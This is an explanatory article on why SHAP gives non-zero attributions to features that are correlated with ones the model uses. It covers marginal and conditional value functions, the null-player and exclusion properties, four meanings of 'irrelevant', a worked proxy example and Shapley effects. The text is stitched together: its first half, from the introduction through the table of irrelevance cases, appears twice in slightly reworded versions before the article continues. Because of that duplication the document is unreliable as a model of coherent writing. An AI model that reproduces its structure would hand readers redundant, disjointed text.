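# Non-zero SHAP values for irrelevant features that are correlated with important ones, and whether filtering by marginal correlation fixes them

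## SHAP values and four meanings of "irrelevant"

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains the predictions of machine-learning models. It assigns each input a SHAP value for each prediction, and these values add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapting a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, lists uses ranging from COVID-19 mortality to the price of gold.

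SHAP charts, which most people read as lists of what matters, sometimes include a feature that cannot affect the model's output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they computed SHAP values in one of the two usual ways and included BMI among the features to explain, BMI received some of the credit and the shares of the model's actual inputs shrank.

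To deal with irrelevant features that have non-zero SHAP values, many analysts filter out every feature that correlates only weakly with the target before they train or explain the model. Whether this helps depends on why the irrelevant feature got a non-zero value and on what "irrelevant" means. The word has at least four meanings, which are not equivalent when features are correlated.

### Shapley's formula

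Here, a model is a function f that takes a row of numbers, called features, and returns a prediction of a target, Y. For example, a model might predict an apartment's rent from its floor area and other features. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

Shapley's own problem had nothing to do with prediction. Some players cooperate and earn a total; how much of it should each one get? Suppose we know what every possible group of players, or coalition, would earn without the rest. Write v(S) for the earnings of coalition S. Let the players join one at a time, and record how much the total rises when player j arrives. That rise depends on who got there first, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of arrival. With p players in all, and s players in coalition S, the average is

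φⱼ = Σ s!(p − s − 1)!/p! · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j. The fraction is simply the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½( v({1,2}) − v({2}) )

The first half covers the order in which player 1 comes first, the second half the order in which player 2 does.

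Molnar illustrates the idea with a shared taxi, simplified here to two passengers. Alice alone would pay $15. Bob alone would pay $25, because he insists on a luxury car. Together they also pay $25, since they live at the same address. Alice adds $15 to an empty taxi and nothing to a taxi with Bob in it, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob adds $25 to an empty taxi and $10 to one with Alice in it, so his share is $17.50, and the two shares add up to the $25 fare.

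When we apply this to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the fare. But a trained model has no v, because it needs a complete row and returns nothing for part of one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) survey 24 ways to compute Shapley values in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, and they note that models are not coalitional games by default, so somebody has to turn them into one.

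### The value function and its two versions

The value function defines what the model is taken to predict when only the features in S are known. Nearly all the disagreement about SHAP and correlated features comes from the choice of value function. The two main versions both keep the known features at their actual values and average the model's output over plausible values of the unknown ones, but they differ in which values count as plausible.

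Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones:

v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_rest) )

Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E( f(X) | X_S = x_S )

Here x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, X_rest for the others, and E for an average.

A made-up model predicts monthly rent, in hundreds of euros above the city average, as 2·area + 1·rooms, with area and rooms measured in standard deviations from their means. Both are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5, so an apartment one standard deviation above average in area has, on average, half a standard deviation more rooms than usual. Suppose we want to explain the prediction for an apartment one standard deviation above average in both. The model predicts 3, or €300 above the average rent.

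Under marginal SHAP, v is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only the area is known (because the rooms average out to zero), 1 when only the rooms are known, and 3 when both are known. So area gets ½·2 + ½·(3 − 1) = 2, and rooms get ½·1 + ½·(3 − 2) = 1. The €200 to €100 split matches the coefficients. For any linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean.

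Conditional SHAP changes v({area}) and v({rooms}). Knowing that the area is one standard deviation above average raises the expected number of rooms, so v({area}) = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Similarly, v({rooms}) = 1 + 2·0.5 = 2. Area now gets ½·2.5 + ½·(3 − 2) = 1.75 and rooms get ½·2 + ½·(3 − 2.5) = 1.25. The total is still €300, but €25 has moved from area to rooms only because the two correlate.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general result for two standardised features with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

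φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first part is the marginal SHAP value, and the second is the transfer caused by correlation, which vanishes when ρ is zero. The two versions also agree for nonlinear models if the features are independent. Knowing some features then reveals nothing about the rest, so the two distributions are the same and every v(S) is equal in both versions. All the differences between the two versions therefore come from dependence among the features.

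Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional" SHAP, and conditional SHAP is also called "observational" SHAP. Marginal SHAP is unrelated to marginal correlation, which is the correlation between one feature and the target, ignoring all other features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, which is hard to compute, and then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal average is the right definition. They reasoned that a program's inputs cause its output, and that setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. Setting inputs by hand and averaging over the rest therefore gives exactly the marginal formula, whatever the causal relations between area and rooms in the world. Chen and colleagues,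 in the 2020 study with the BMI example, said that the choice depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data. Rozenfeld calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed, but according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it has become the standard one.

Each version also has a practical weakness. Marginal SHAP feeds the model rows that could not exist. If one feature is age and another records a driving licence, mixing their values freely will produce ten-year-olds with licences, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Conditional SHAP avoids such rows but requires a distribution that nobody knows. In their survey, Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a data set has exactly that height, so there is almost nobody to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in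 *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if every value in a row is unique in the data, the first feature added always receives the whole difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction. All features therefore end up with equal shares, however the model uses them.

Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a sparse linear model on 442 diabetes patients. The model gave nonzero weight to only three of ten measurements, but conditional SHAP still credited the other seven. Some of that credit may come from having too little data. The BMI example is clearer because the researchers assumed a normal distribution and estimated its correlations from the sample, so the credit for BMI can only have come from correlation.

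Users often get marginal or conditional SHAP without having chosen between them. The survey classifies KernelSHAP (the general-purpose algorithm of the 2017 paper) and the "interventional" setting of TreeSHAP (the fast algorithm for tree models) as marginal SHAP. It classifies the "path-dependent" setting of TreeSHAP as a rough form of conditional SHAP.

### A guarantee about the game

Much of the prestige of Shapley's formula comes from a proof that it is the only way to divide a total among players that meets four requirements: the shares add up to the total; players who contribute equally get equal shares; a player's share in two games played together is the sum of its shares in each; and a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. The last requirement, called the null-player property, is that if v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φⱼ = 0.

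Whether a feature that the model ignores is sure to get a SHAP value of zero depends on the value function. With the marginal value function, it is. Changing an input that f does not depend on never changes f, so it never changes an average of f, and the feature is a null player. Molnar defines the marginal value function, so he is correct that a feature with a coefficient of zero in a sparse linear regression is sure to have a SHAP value of zero for every row.

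The null-player property is a condition on the value function v, not on the model f, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a property of one need not carry over to the other. Under conditional SHAP, a feature that f never uses can still change v, because its value carries information about features that f does use. Such a feature is not a null player, so it can receive a non-zero SHAP value without contradicting the theorem. Janzing and colleagues resolve the same apparent paradox in the same way.

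Anyone who wants unused features to get zero therefore needs a separate requirement, stated in terms of the model. This requirement, the exclusion property, gives zero to any input that the function does not depend on, however strongly that input correlates with the others. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Dummy, which can be confusing because many textbooks use that name for the null-player property.

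Under the null-player property, a null player gets a value of zero, but a zero does not prove that the player was null. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that a feature can raise the prediction when it joins some coalitions and lower it when it joins others, so its average contribution can be zero. They add that nobody has shown such cancellation to be common in practice.

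### From single predictions to a ranking

Each SHAP value belongs to one row, but the chart that most people look at covers the whole data set. SHAP's *bar plot* page defines the global importance of a feature as the mean of its absolute SHAP values over all the rows supplied. The plot draws one bar per feature, longest first, and shows at most ten by default.

In the rent model, every SHAP value is a weighted sum of normal variables, so the mean absolute values are easy to calculate. Under marginal SHAP they are about €160 for area and €80 for rooms. Under conditional SHAP they are about €163 and €111. Area still ranks first, but the gap narrows from about €80 to about €52.

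An irrelevant feature can have a bar even when its SHAP values average to zero, because the bar shows the average of absolute values, which cannot cancel across rows. A feature that adds €5 to half of the predictions and subtracts €5 from the other half has a signed average of zero and a bar of €5. Its bar disappears only if its SHAP value is zero in every row. In a model with dozens of inputs, one should therefore expect a tail of short bars, and some of them may push a feature of real interest off a ten-bar chart. The length of a bar does not show why the feature received its SHAP values.

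### Four ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues observe that calling a feature irrelevant always means claiming that some particular quantity equals zero, and that researchers differ about which quantity. Four of their notions of irrelevance matter here.

A feature can be irrelevant because the model doesn't use it, meaning that changing it while holding every other input fixed never changes the output. This is a property of one trained model, and defining it requires no data. Another model trained on the same rows may use the feature.

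A feature can be irrelevant in the sense that it has no marginal association with the target Y, meaning the two are statistically independent when all other features are ignored. Some researchers require explanations to satisfy the statistical association property, under which only features associated with the target may get non-zero importance. A marginal-correlation filter screens for this kind of irrelevance, but imperfectly, because correlation measures only linear relations. For example, if X is a standard normal variable and Y = X², X determines Y completely, but their correlation is zero.

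A feature can be redundant, meaning that it adds no information about Y once the other features are known. Redundancy depends on which other features the data set contains, so deleting a column may make a redundant feature the best remaining predictor of Y.

A feature can also be irrelevant in the sense that changing it in the world would not change the target. A barometer reading predicts storms quite well, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. No statistical summary of X and Y can establish whether a feature has an effect without some assumption about what causes what.

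Raskutti and colleagues study a fifth meaning, in which removing the feature does not raise the lowest prediction error that a given class of models can reach. They prove that this is equivalent to redundancy if the class is rich enough and the error measure is suitable. Logicians who study classifiers use another meaning, based on the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction.

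Three small examples show that being unused, having no marginal association and being redundant are separate properties, and that none of them implies another.

Suppose Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent causes of Y, and a poor model returns X1. The model does not use X2, but X2 is associated with Y and adds information that X1 lacks.

Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coin flips, Y is their XOR (1 when they differ and 0 when they match), and the model computes the same rule. X1 alone is useless for predicting Y, because Y is 1 half of the time whatever the value of X1. But X1 and X2 together determine Y, and the model uses X1 on every row.

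Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, let Y = X1, and let the model return the average of X1 and X2. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, but it is perfectly correlated with Y and the model uses it.

In a fourth example, also from Raskutti and colleagues, X causally determines M, M causally determines Y, and the model uses only M. X is unused and redundant, but changing X would change M and therefore Y. A doctor who can treat X but not M would make a serious mistake by calling X irrelevant.

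The table lists these cases. A "yes" means that the feature is irrelevant in that column's sense. The last two rows are for the data sets described below.

| Feature | Unused by the model | No marginal association | Redundant given the rest | No effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2, where Y = X1 + X2 and the model returns X1 | yes | no | no | no |
| X1, where Y is the XOR of X1 and X2 | no | yes | no | no |
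| X2, a copy of X1, where Y = X1 and the model averages both | no | no | yes | yes |
| X in the chain X → M → Y, where the model reads M | yes | no | yes | no |
| X2 in the proxy data | depends on the model | no | yes | yes |
| X2 in the suppressor data | no, in any accurate model | yes | no | yes |

The table records an effect for X1 in the XOR example because flipping X1 always flips Y, but this entry is debatable. The formal definition from Raskutti and colleagues compares the distribution of Y over the whole population, which stays half ones and half zeros regardless of how X1 is set. Under that definition, X1 has no effect. But they count such features as causally relevant when summarizing their simulations, and I think most people would agree.

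## SHAP values and four meanings of "irrelevant"

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input a number, the SHAP value, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), adapting a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. SHAP is now widely used, and Molnar's *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (2023) lists applications ranging from COVID-19 mortality to the price of gold.

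Many users read a SHAP chart as a list of the inputs that matter to a model, but the chart can include an input the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model but included it when they computed SHAP values in one of the two usual ways. BMI received a share of the credit, and the shares of the other inputs shrank.

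Analysts often deal with irrelevant features that have non-zero SHAP values by dropping every feature that correlates only weakly with the prediction target before they train or explain the model. Whether this helps depends on how the feature got a non-zero SHAP value and on what "irrelevant" means. The word has at least four meanings, which are not equivalent when features are correlated.

### Shapley's formula

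Here, a model is a function f that takes a row of numbers and returns a prediction. Each number is a feature, such as an apartment's floor area. The target, Y, is the quantity to predict, such as the rent. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

Shapley's own problem had nothing to do with prediction. Some players cooperate and earn a total; how much of it should each one get? Every possible group of players, or coalition, would earn some amount without the rest. Write v(S) for the earnings of coalition S. Let the players join one at a time, and record how much the total rises when player j arrives. That rise depends on who got there first, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of arrival. With p players in all, and s players in coalition S, the average is

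φⱼ = Σ s!(p − s − 1)!/p! · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j. The fraction is simply the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½( v({1,2}) − v({2}) )

The first half covers the order in which player 1 arrives first, the second half the order in which player 2 does.

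Molnar illustrates the idea with a shared taxi, simplified here to two passengers. Alice alone would pay $15, and Bob alone would pay $25 because he insists on a luxury car. Together they would pay $25 because they live at the same address. Alice adds $15 to the fare if the taxi is empty and nothing if Bob is already in it, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob adds $25 if the taxi is empty and $10 if Alice is already in it, so his share is $17.50, and the two shares add up to the $25 fare.

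When we apply this to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the fare. But a trained model has no v, because it needs a complete row and can't make a prediction from part of one. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) put it in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, models are not coalitional games by default, so someone has to define v.

### The value function and its two versions

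The value function gives a prediction for the case in which only the features in S are known. Nearly all the disagreement about SHAP and correlated features is about how to compute this prediction. The two main versions both keep the known features at their actual values and average the model's output over plausible values of the unknown ones, but they differ in which values count as plausible.

Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones:

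v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_rest) )

Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

v(S) = E( f(X) | X_S = x_S )

Here x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, X_rest for the other features, and E for an average.

A made-up model predicts monthly rent, in hundreds of euros above the city average, as 2·area + 1·rooms, where area and rooms are measured in standard deviations from their means. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.5, so an apartment one standard deviation above average in area is, on average, half a standard deviation above average in rooms. The prediction to be explained is for an apartment one standard deviation above average in both, which the model puts at 3, or €300 above the average rent.

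Under marginal SHAP, knowing nothing gives v = 0. Knowing only the area gives 2, because the rooms term averages to zero. Knowing only the rooms gives 1, and knowing both gives 3. So area gets ½·2 + ½·(3 − 1) = 2, and rooms get ½·1 + ½·(3 − 2) = 1. The split is €200 to €100, matching the coefficients. For any linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean.

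Conditional SHAP changes v({area}) and v({rooms}). When area is one standard deviation above average, the expected number of rooms is also above average, so v({area}) = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Similarly, v({rooms}) = 1 + 2·0.5 = 2. Area now gets ½·2.5 + ½·(3 − 2) = 1.75 and rooms get ½·2 + ½·(3 − 2.5) = 1.25. The total is still €300, but €25 has moved from area to rooms only because the two are correlated.

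Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general result for a linear model of two standardised features with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The term β₁x₁ is the marginal SHAP value, and the rest is the transfer caused by correlation, which is zero when ρ = 0. Marginal and conditional SHAP also agree for nonlinear models when the features are independent, because the marginal and conditional distributions are then the same and give the same v(S) for every S. Any difference between the two kinds of SHAP value therefore comes from dependence among the features.

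Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional" SHAP, and conditional SHAP is called "observational" SHAP. Statisticians also use "marginal" to describe the correlation between one feature and the target, ignoring all other features. This marginal correlation is unrelated to marginal SHAP.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, which is hard to compute, and then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal average is the right definition. Their reasoning is causal. The inputs to a program cause its output, and setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged. Setting some inputs by hand and averaging over the rest therefore gives exactly the marginal formula, whatever the causal relations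 between area and rooms in the world.

Chen and colleagues, in the 2020 study with the BMI example, argued that the choice depends on whether one wants to describe the model or the data. Rozenfeld calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed, but according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it has become the standard one.

Each version also has a practical weakness. Marginal SHAP feeds the model rows that could not exist. If one feature is age and another records a driving licence, mixing values freely will produce licensed ten-year-olds, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Conditional SHAP avoids such rows but needs a distribution that nobody knows. Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a data set has exactly that height, so there is almost nobody to average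 over. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that if every value in a row is unique in the data, the first feature added always gets the whole gap, so all features end up with equal shares, whatever the model does with them.

Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a sparse linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model gave weight to only three of the ten measurements, but conditional SHAP also credited the other seven. Some of that credit may result from having too little data. The BMI example is clearer evidence because they assumed a normal distribution and estimated its correlations from the sample, so the credit for BMI can only have come from correlation.

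Users often get marginal or conditional SHAP without choosing between them. In the survey's classification, KernelSHAP (the general-purpose algorithm of the 2017 paper) and the "interventional" setting of TreeSHAP (a fast algorithm for tree models) compute marginal SHAP. The "path-dependent" setting of TreeSHAP computes a rough form of conditional SHAP.

### A guarantee about the game

Shapley proved that his formula is the only way to divide a total among players that meets four requirements: the shares add up to the total; players who contribute equally get equal shares; the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares for each; and a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. The last requirement is called the null-player property: if v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φⱼ = 0.

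With the marginal value function, a feature that the model ignores always gets a SHAP value of zero. Changing an input that f does not depend on never changes f, so it never changes an average of f, and the feature is a null player. Molnar defines SHAP values with this value function, so he is correct that a feature with a coefficient of zero in a sparse linear regression has a SHAP value of zero for every row.

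But the null-player property is a condition on the value function v, not on the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a property of one need not carry over to the other. Under conditional SHAP, a feature that f doesn't use can still change v, because its value carries information about features that f does use. Such a feature is not a null player, so it can receive a non-zero SHAP value without contradicting the theorem. Janzing and colleagues resolve the same apparent paradox in the same way.

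Guaranteeing zero for unused features therefore takes a separate requirement that refers to the model itself, called the exclusion property. An input that the model's function does not depend on must get zero, however strongly it correlates with the others. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property Dummy, a name other writers use for the null-player property.

The null-player property guarantees that a null player gets zero, but a player that gets zero is not necessarily null. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance* that a feature can raise the prediction when it joins some coalitions and lower it when it joins others, and these effects can average to zero. They do not claim that such cancellation is common in practice.

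### From single predictions to a ranking

The SHAP values discussed so far each belong to one row, but the chart that most users look at covers the whole data set. SHAP's *bar plot* page defines a feature's global importance as the mean of its absolute SHAP values over all rows. The plot draws one bar per feature and shows at most ten by default.

For the rent model, the averages are easy to work out because every SHAP value is a weighted sum of normal variables. They are about €160 for area and €80 for rooms under marginal SHAP, and about €163 and €111 under conditional SHAP. Area still ranks first, but the gap narrows from about €80 to about €52.

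Because the bars average absolute SHAP values, an irrelevant feature's positive and negative values can't cancel across rows. A feature that adds €5 to half of the predictions and subtracts €5 from the other half has a signed average of zero but a bar of €5. Its bar disappears only if its SHAP value is zero in every row, and the bar's length doesn't show why the values are non-zero. A model with dozens of inputs will probably have a tail of short bars, and sometimes an irrelevant feature will push a useful one off a ten-bar chart.

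### Four ways to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues observe that calling a feature irrelevant always means claiming that a particular quantity equals zero, and that researchers differ about which quantity. Four of their notions of irrelevance matter here.

A feature can be irrelevant because the model doesn't use it, meaning that changing its value while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the output. This definition requires no data and applies to a particular model. One model may use a feature that another model trained on the same rows does not.

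A feature can be irrelevant in the sense that it has no marginal association with the target Y, meaning that on its own it carries no information about Y. Some researchers require explanations to satisfy the statistical association property, under which only features associated with the target may get non-zero importance. A marginal-correlation filter screens for this kind of irrelevance, but imperfectly, because correlation measures only linear relations. For example, if X is a standard normal variable and Y = X², then X determines Y completely but their correlation is zero.

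A feature can be redundant, meaning that it adds no information about Y once the other features are known. Redundancy depends on which other features the data set contains, so deleting a column may make a redundant feature the best one left.

A feature can also have no causal effect, meaning that changing it would not change the target. A barometer reading predicts storms quite well, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm. Data on X and Y cannot show whether a feature has an effect without some assumption about what causes what.

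Raskutti and colleagues also consider a fifth meaning, in which a feature is irrelevant if removing it does not raise the lowest prediction error that a given class of models can reach. They prove that this is equivalent to redundancy if the class is rich enough and the error measure is suitable. Logicians who study classifiers use another definition, based on the smallest sets of feature values that are enough to determine a prediction.

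Three small examples show that a feature can be unused, have no marginal association or be redundant without having either of the other two properties.

Suppose Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent causes of Y, and a poor model returns only X1. The model does not use X2, but X2 is associated with Y and provides information about Y that X1 does not.

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function). Let the model compute the same rule. X1 alone doesn't help predict Y, because Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of X1. But X1 and X2 together determine Y, and the model uses X1 on every row.

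Let X2 be an exact copy of X1, let Y = X1, and let the model return the average of X1 and X2. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, but it correlates perfectly with Y and the model uses it.

In a causal example from Raskutti and colleagues, X determines M, M determines Y, and the model uses only M. X is unused by the model and redundant given M, but changing X would change M and therefore Y. A doctor who can treat X but can't treat M directly would make a serious mistake by calling X irrelevant.

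The table lists these cases, with "yes" where the feature is irrelevant in that column's sense. Its last two rows are for the two data sets described after the table.

| Feature | Unused by the model | No marginal association | Redundant given the rest | No effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2, where Y = X1 + X2 and the model returns X1 | yes | no | no | no |
| X1, where Y is the XOR of X1 and X2 | no | yes | no | no |
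| X2, a copy of X1, where Y = X1 and the model averages both | no | no | yes | yes |
| X in the chain X → M → Y, where the model reads M | yes | no | yes | no |
| X2 in the proxy data | depends on the model | no | yes | yes |
| X2 in the suppressor data | no, in any accurate model | yes | no | yes |

The table's entry for the XOR example is debatable. It records an effect because flipping X1 always flips Y. But the formal definition that Raskutti and colleagues give compares the distribution of Y over the whole population, which stays half ones and half zeros however X1 is set. By that definition, X1 has no effect. They still count features of this type as causally relevant when summarizing their simulations, which is closer to how most people would use the word.

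The meanings coincide under certain conditions, and the same paper proves several such results. If an experimenter assigns a feature at random, as in a clinical trial, the feature has no marginal association with Y exactly when it has no effect on the distribution of Y. If a feature is independent of all the others, redundancy implies no marginal association, but XOR shows that the reverse can still fail. If the model is the exact, noiseless function that generates Y, and the other features never determine the value of the feature in question, that feature is unused exactly when it is redundant. An ordinary table of observational data, with correlated columns and a noisy target, meets none of these conditions.

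If a bank deletes the gender column from its lending data, gender is unused, but predictions may still depend on it through other columns that carry the same information. Deleting the column therefore doesn't guarantee demographic parity, a common fairness criterion that requires predictions to be statistically independent of gender. It also doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's gender would not change the prediction.

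### Two data sets

Two artificial data sets are simple enough to follow by hand and between them contain both of the awkward kinds of feature.

The proxy data have two standard normal features, X1 and X2, with correlation 0.8. The target is Y = 2·X1 + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both features. X2 can be generated as 0.8·X1 plus 0.6 times an independent standard normal variable. X2 is a proxy because it plays no part in producing Y but carries information about X1, which does. Its correlation with Y is about 0.72, but it gives no further information about Y once X1 is known.

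One of Raskutti and colleagues' simulated data sets has the same structure, with three features that drive the target and a noisy copy of each. They classify the copies as irrelevant in every sense except marginal association because they took the true function as their model, and it ignores the copies. A model fitted to a finite sample may well give X2 some weight.

In the suppressor data, the target Y and a noise variable D are independent standard normal variables, and the features are X1 = Y + D and X2 = D. X1 is like a microphone that picks up a voice (Y) and a hum (D), and X2 is like a second microphone that picks up only the hum. X2 has no association with Y, and changing it would not change Y. But Y = X1 − X2, so a model with both features can recover the target exactly, while a model with only X1 cannot. A feature like X2, which is unrelated to the target but improves prediction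 by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor.

In both data sets, all the variables are jointly normal and all the relations are linear, so the conditional averages have exact formulas and readers can check the SHAP values by hand.

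## Credit for a feature the model does not use

An irrelevant feature can get a non-zero SHAP value most simply when the value function assigns it credit even though the model does not use it, as in the BMI example. The proxy data are small enough to trace that credit step by step.

Suppose the trained model is f(x) = 2·x1, which is the true relation without the noise. The model does not use X2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. For a row where both features equal 1, the prediction is 2. The average prediction is 0, so the two SHAP values must add up to 2.

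Shapley's formula needs four values of v. With neither feature known, v(∅) = 0. Both v({1}) and v({1,2}) equal 2, because X1 alone determines the prediction. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same result for these three values but differ on v({2}), the prediction when X2 is known and X1 is not.

Conditional SHAP averages over the values of X1 that occur together with X2 = 1. Their mean is 0.8, so v({2}) = 2·0.8 = 1.6. X2 adds 1.6 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives after X1:

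φ₂ = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2

Marginal SHAP averages over all values of X1, whatever the value of X2. The mean of X1 is 0, so v({2}) = 0. X2 adds nothing whether it enters before or after X1, so X1 gets the full 2.

For any coefficient β and correlation ρ, the same steps give the conditional values φ₂ = ½·ρ·β·x2 and φ₁ = β·x1 − ½·ρ·β·x2. Rozenfeld's two-feature formula reduces to these values when one coefficient is zero. The credit for X2 depends on X2's own value, so some explanations are strange. In a row with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the prediction equals the average, but X2 gets 0.8 and X1 gets −0.8. In a row with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the prediction is 2 above the average, but X2 gets −0.8 and X1 gets 2.8.

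On a bar plot, conditional SHAP would give X2 a bar of about 0.64 and X1 a bar of 1.15. Marginal SHAP would give X1 a bar of 1.60 and X2 none.

This calculation doesn't use the target Y, so X2 would get the same 0.8 even if the model predicted Y badly. The credit comes from f and the correlation between the two inputs. It also depends on which columns the analyst chooses to explain. If the table held nine exact copies of X1, all unused by the model, whichever of the ten columns came first in an ordering would get all the credit. Averaged over the orderings, each column would get a tenth, including the one the model uses.

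### A perfect copy

Janzing and colleagues take the correlation to its limit. In their example X1 and X2 are coin flips that always agree, and the model is f = x1. Under conditional SHAP, v(∅) = ½, v({1}) = x1, v({2}) = x2, which equals x1, and v({1,2}) = x1. So

φ₂ = ½(x1 − ½) + ½(x1 − x1) = x1/2 − ¼

X1 and X2 each get ¼ when the coins show 1 and −¼ when they show 0. Under marginal SHAP, v({2}) stays at ½, so X2 gets zero.

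As with BMI, the non-zero value doesn't violate the null-player property, which applies to the game, not to f. Adding X2 before X1 changes the game's value from ½ to x2, so X2 is not a null player.

The case where X2 is an exact copy of X1 also helps explain why people disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal SHAP. If one model returns x1, another returns x2 and a third returns their average, all three make the same predictions on every row that can occur. Conditional SHAP evaluates the models only on such rows, so it splits the credit equally between X1 and X2 for all three. Marginal SHAP also uses impossible rows where x1 and x2 differ, so it gives all the credit to X1 for the first model, all to X2 for the second, and half to each for the third. People who think the models' differences on impossible rows are worth reporting will prefer marginal SHAP.

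### Shapley's joke

Engineers came across the same effect in a different setting. Global sensitivity analysis asks which uncertain inputs of a numerical simulation, such as a flood model, contribute most to the spread of its output. The statistician Art Owen proposed in 2014 to answer this with Shapley's formula. The inputs are the players, and the value of a coalition is the share of the output's variance that its members explain:

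v(S) = Var( E( f(X) | X_S ) ) / Var( f(X) )

The resulting shares, called Shapley effects, are never negative and add up to 1, even when the inputs are correlated. They describe the whole population rather than a single row.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, worked out what happens to an input that the simulation doesn't use. Let f = X1, with X1 and X2 standard normal and correlated at ρ. X1 explains all the variance, so v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1. X2 alone explains ρ² of it. The Shapley effect of X2 is therefore

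½(ρ² − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ρ²/2

and X1 gets the remaining 1 − ρ²/2. Multiplying f by a constant changes nothing, so the model f = 2·x1 on the proxy data gives X2 a share of 0.32. The square makes this share shrink quickly when the correlation is weak. At ρ = 0.3 it is only 0.045, while in a row with both features equal to 1, conditional SHAP would still give X2 15% of the gap.

Statisticians who study regression called the missing guarantee the exclusion property well before SHAP existed. In sensitivity analysis, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call the credit given to an unused feature "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) lists two more names for it, "violation of the exclusion property" and "correlation distortion".

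Whether it does harm to credit an input the model doesn't use depends on the task. One common task is factor fixing, which means finding inputs that an engineer can hold constant without changing the output much. Iooss and Prieur considered Shapley effects suitable for this, because an effect near zero rules out both a direct contribution and one through correlation. Herin and colleagues object that an input with a large effect may still be absent from the simulation, so an engineer who freezes only the inputs with small effects may keep some that do nothing. They propose a different allocation rule that restores the exclusion property, under which an unused input gets zero credit.

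Variance shares without Shapley's averaging can be used to identify a feature that explains variance only through correlation. In Iooss and Prieur's example, X2 explains a variance of ρ² on its own, but no variance remains once all the other inputs are known. The output is therefore a function of the other inputs alone, so any variance that X2 explains must come from its correlation with them. Shapley's formula averages the two figures and loses this information.

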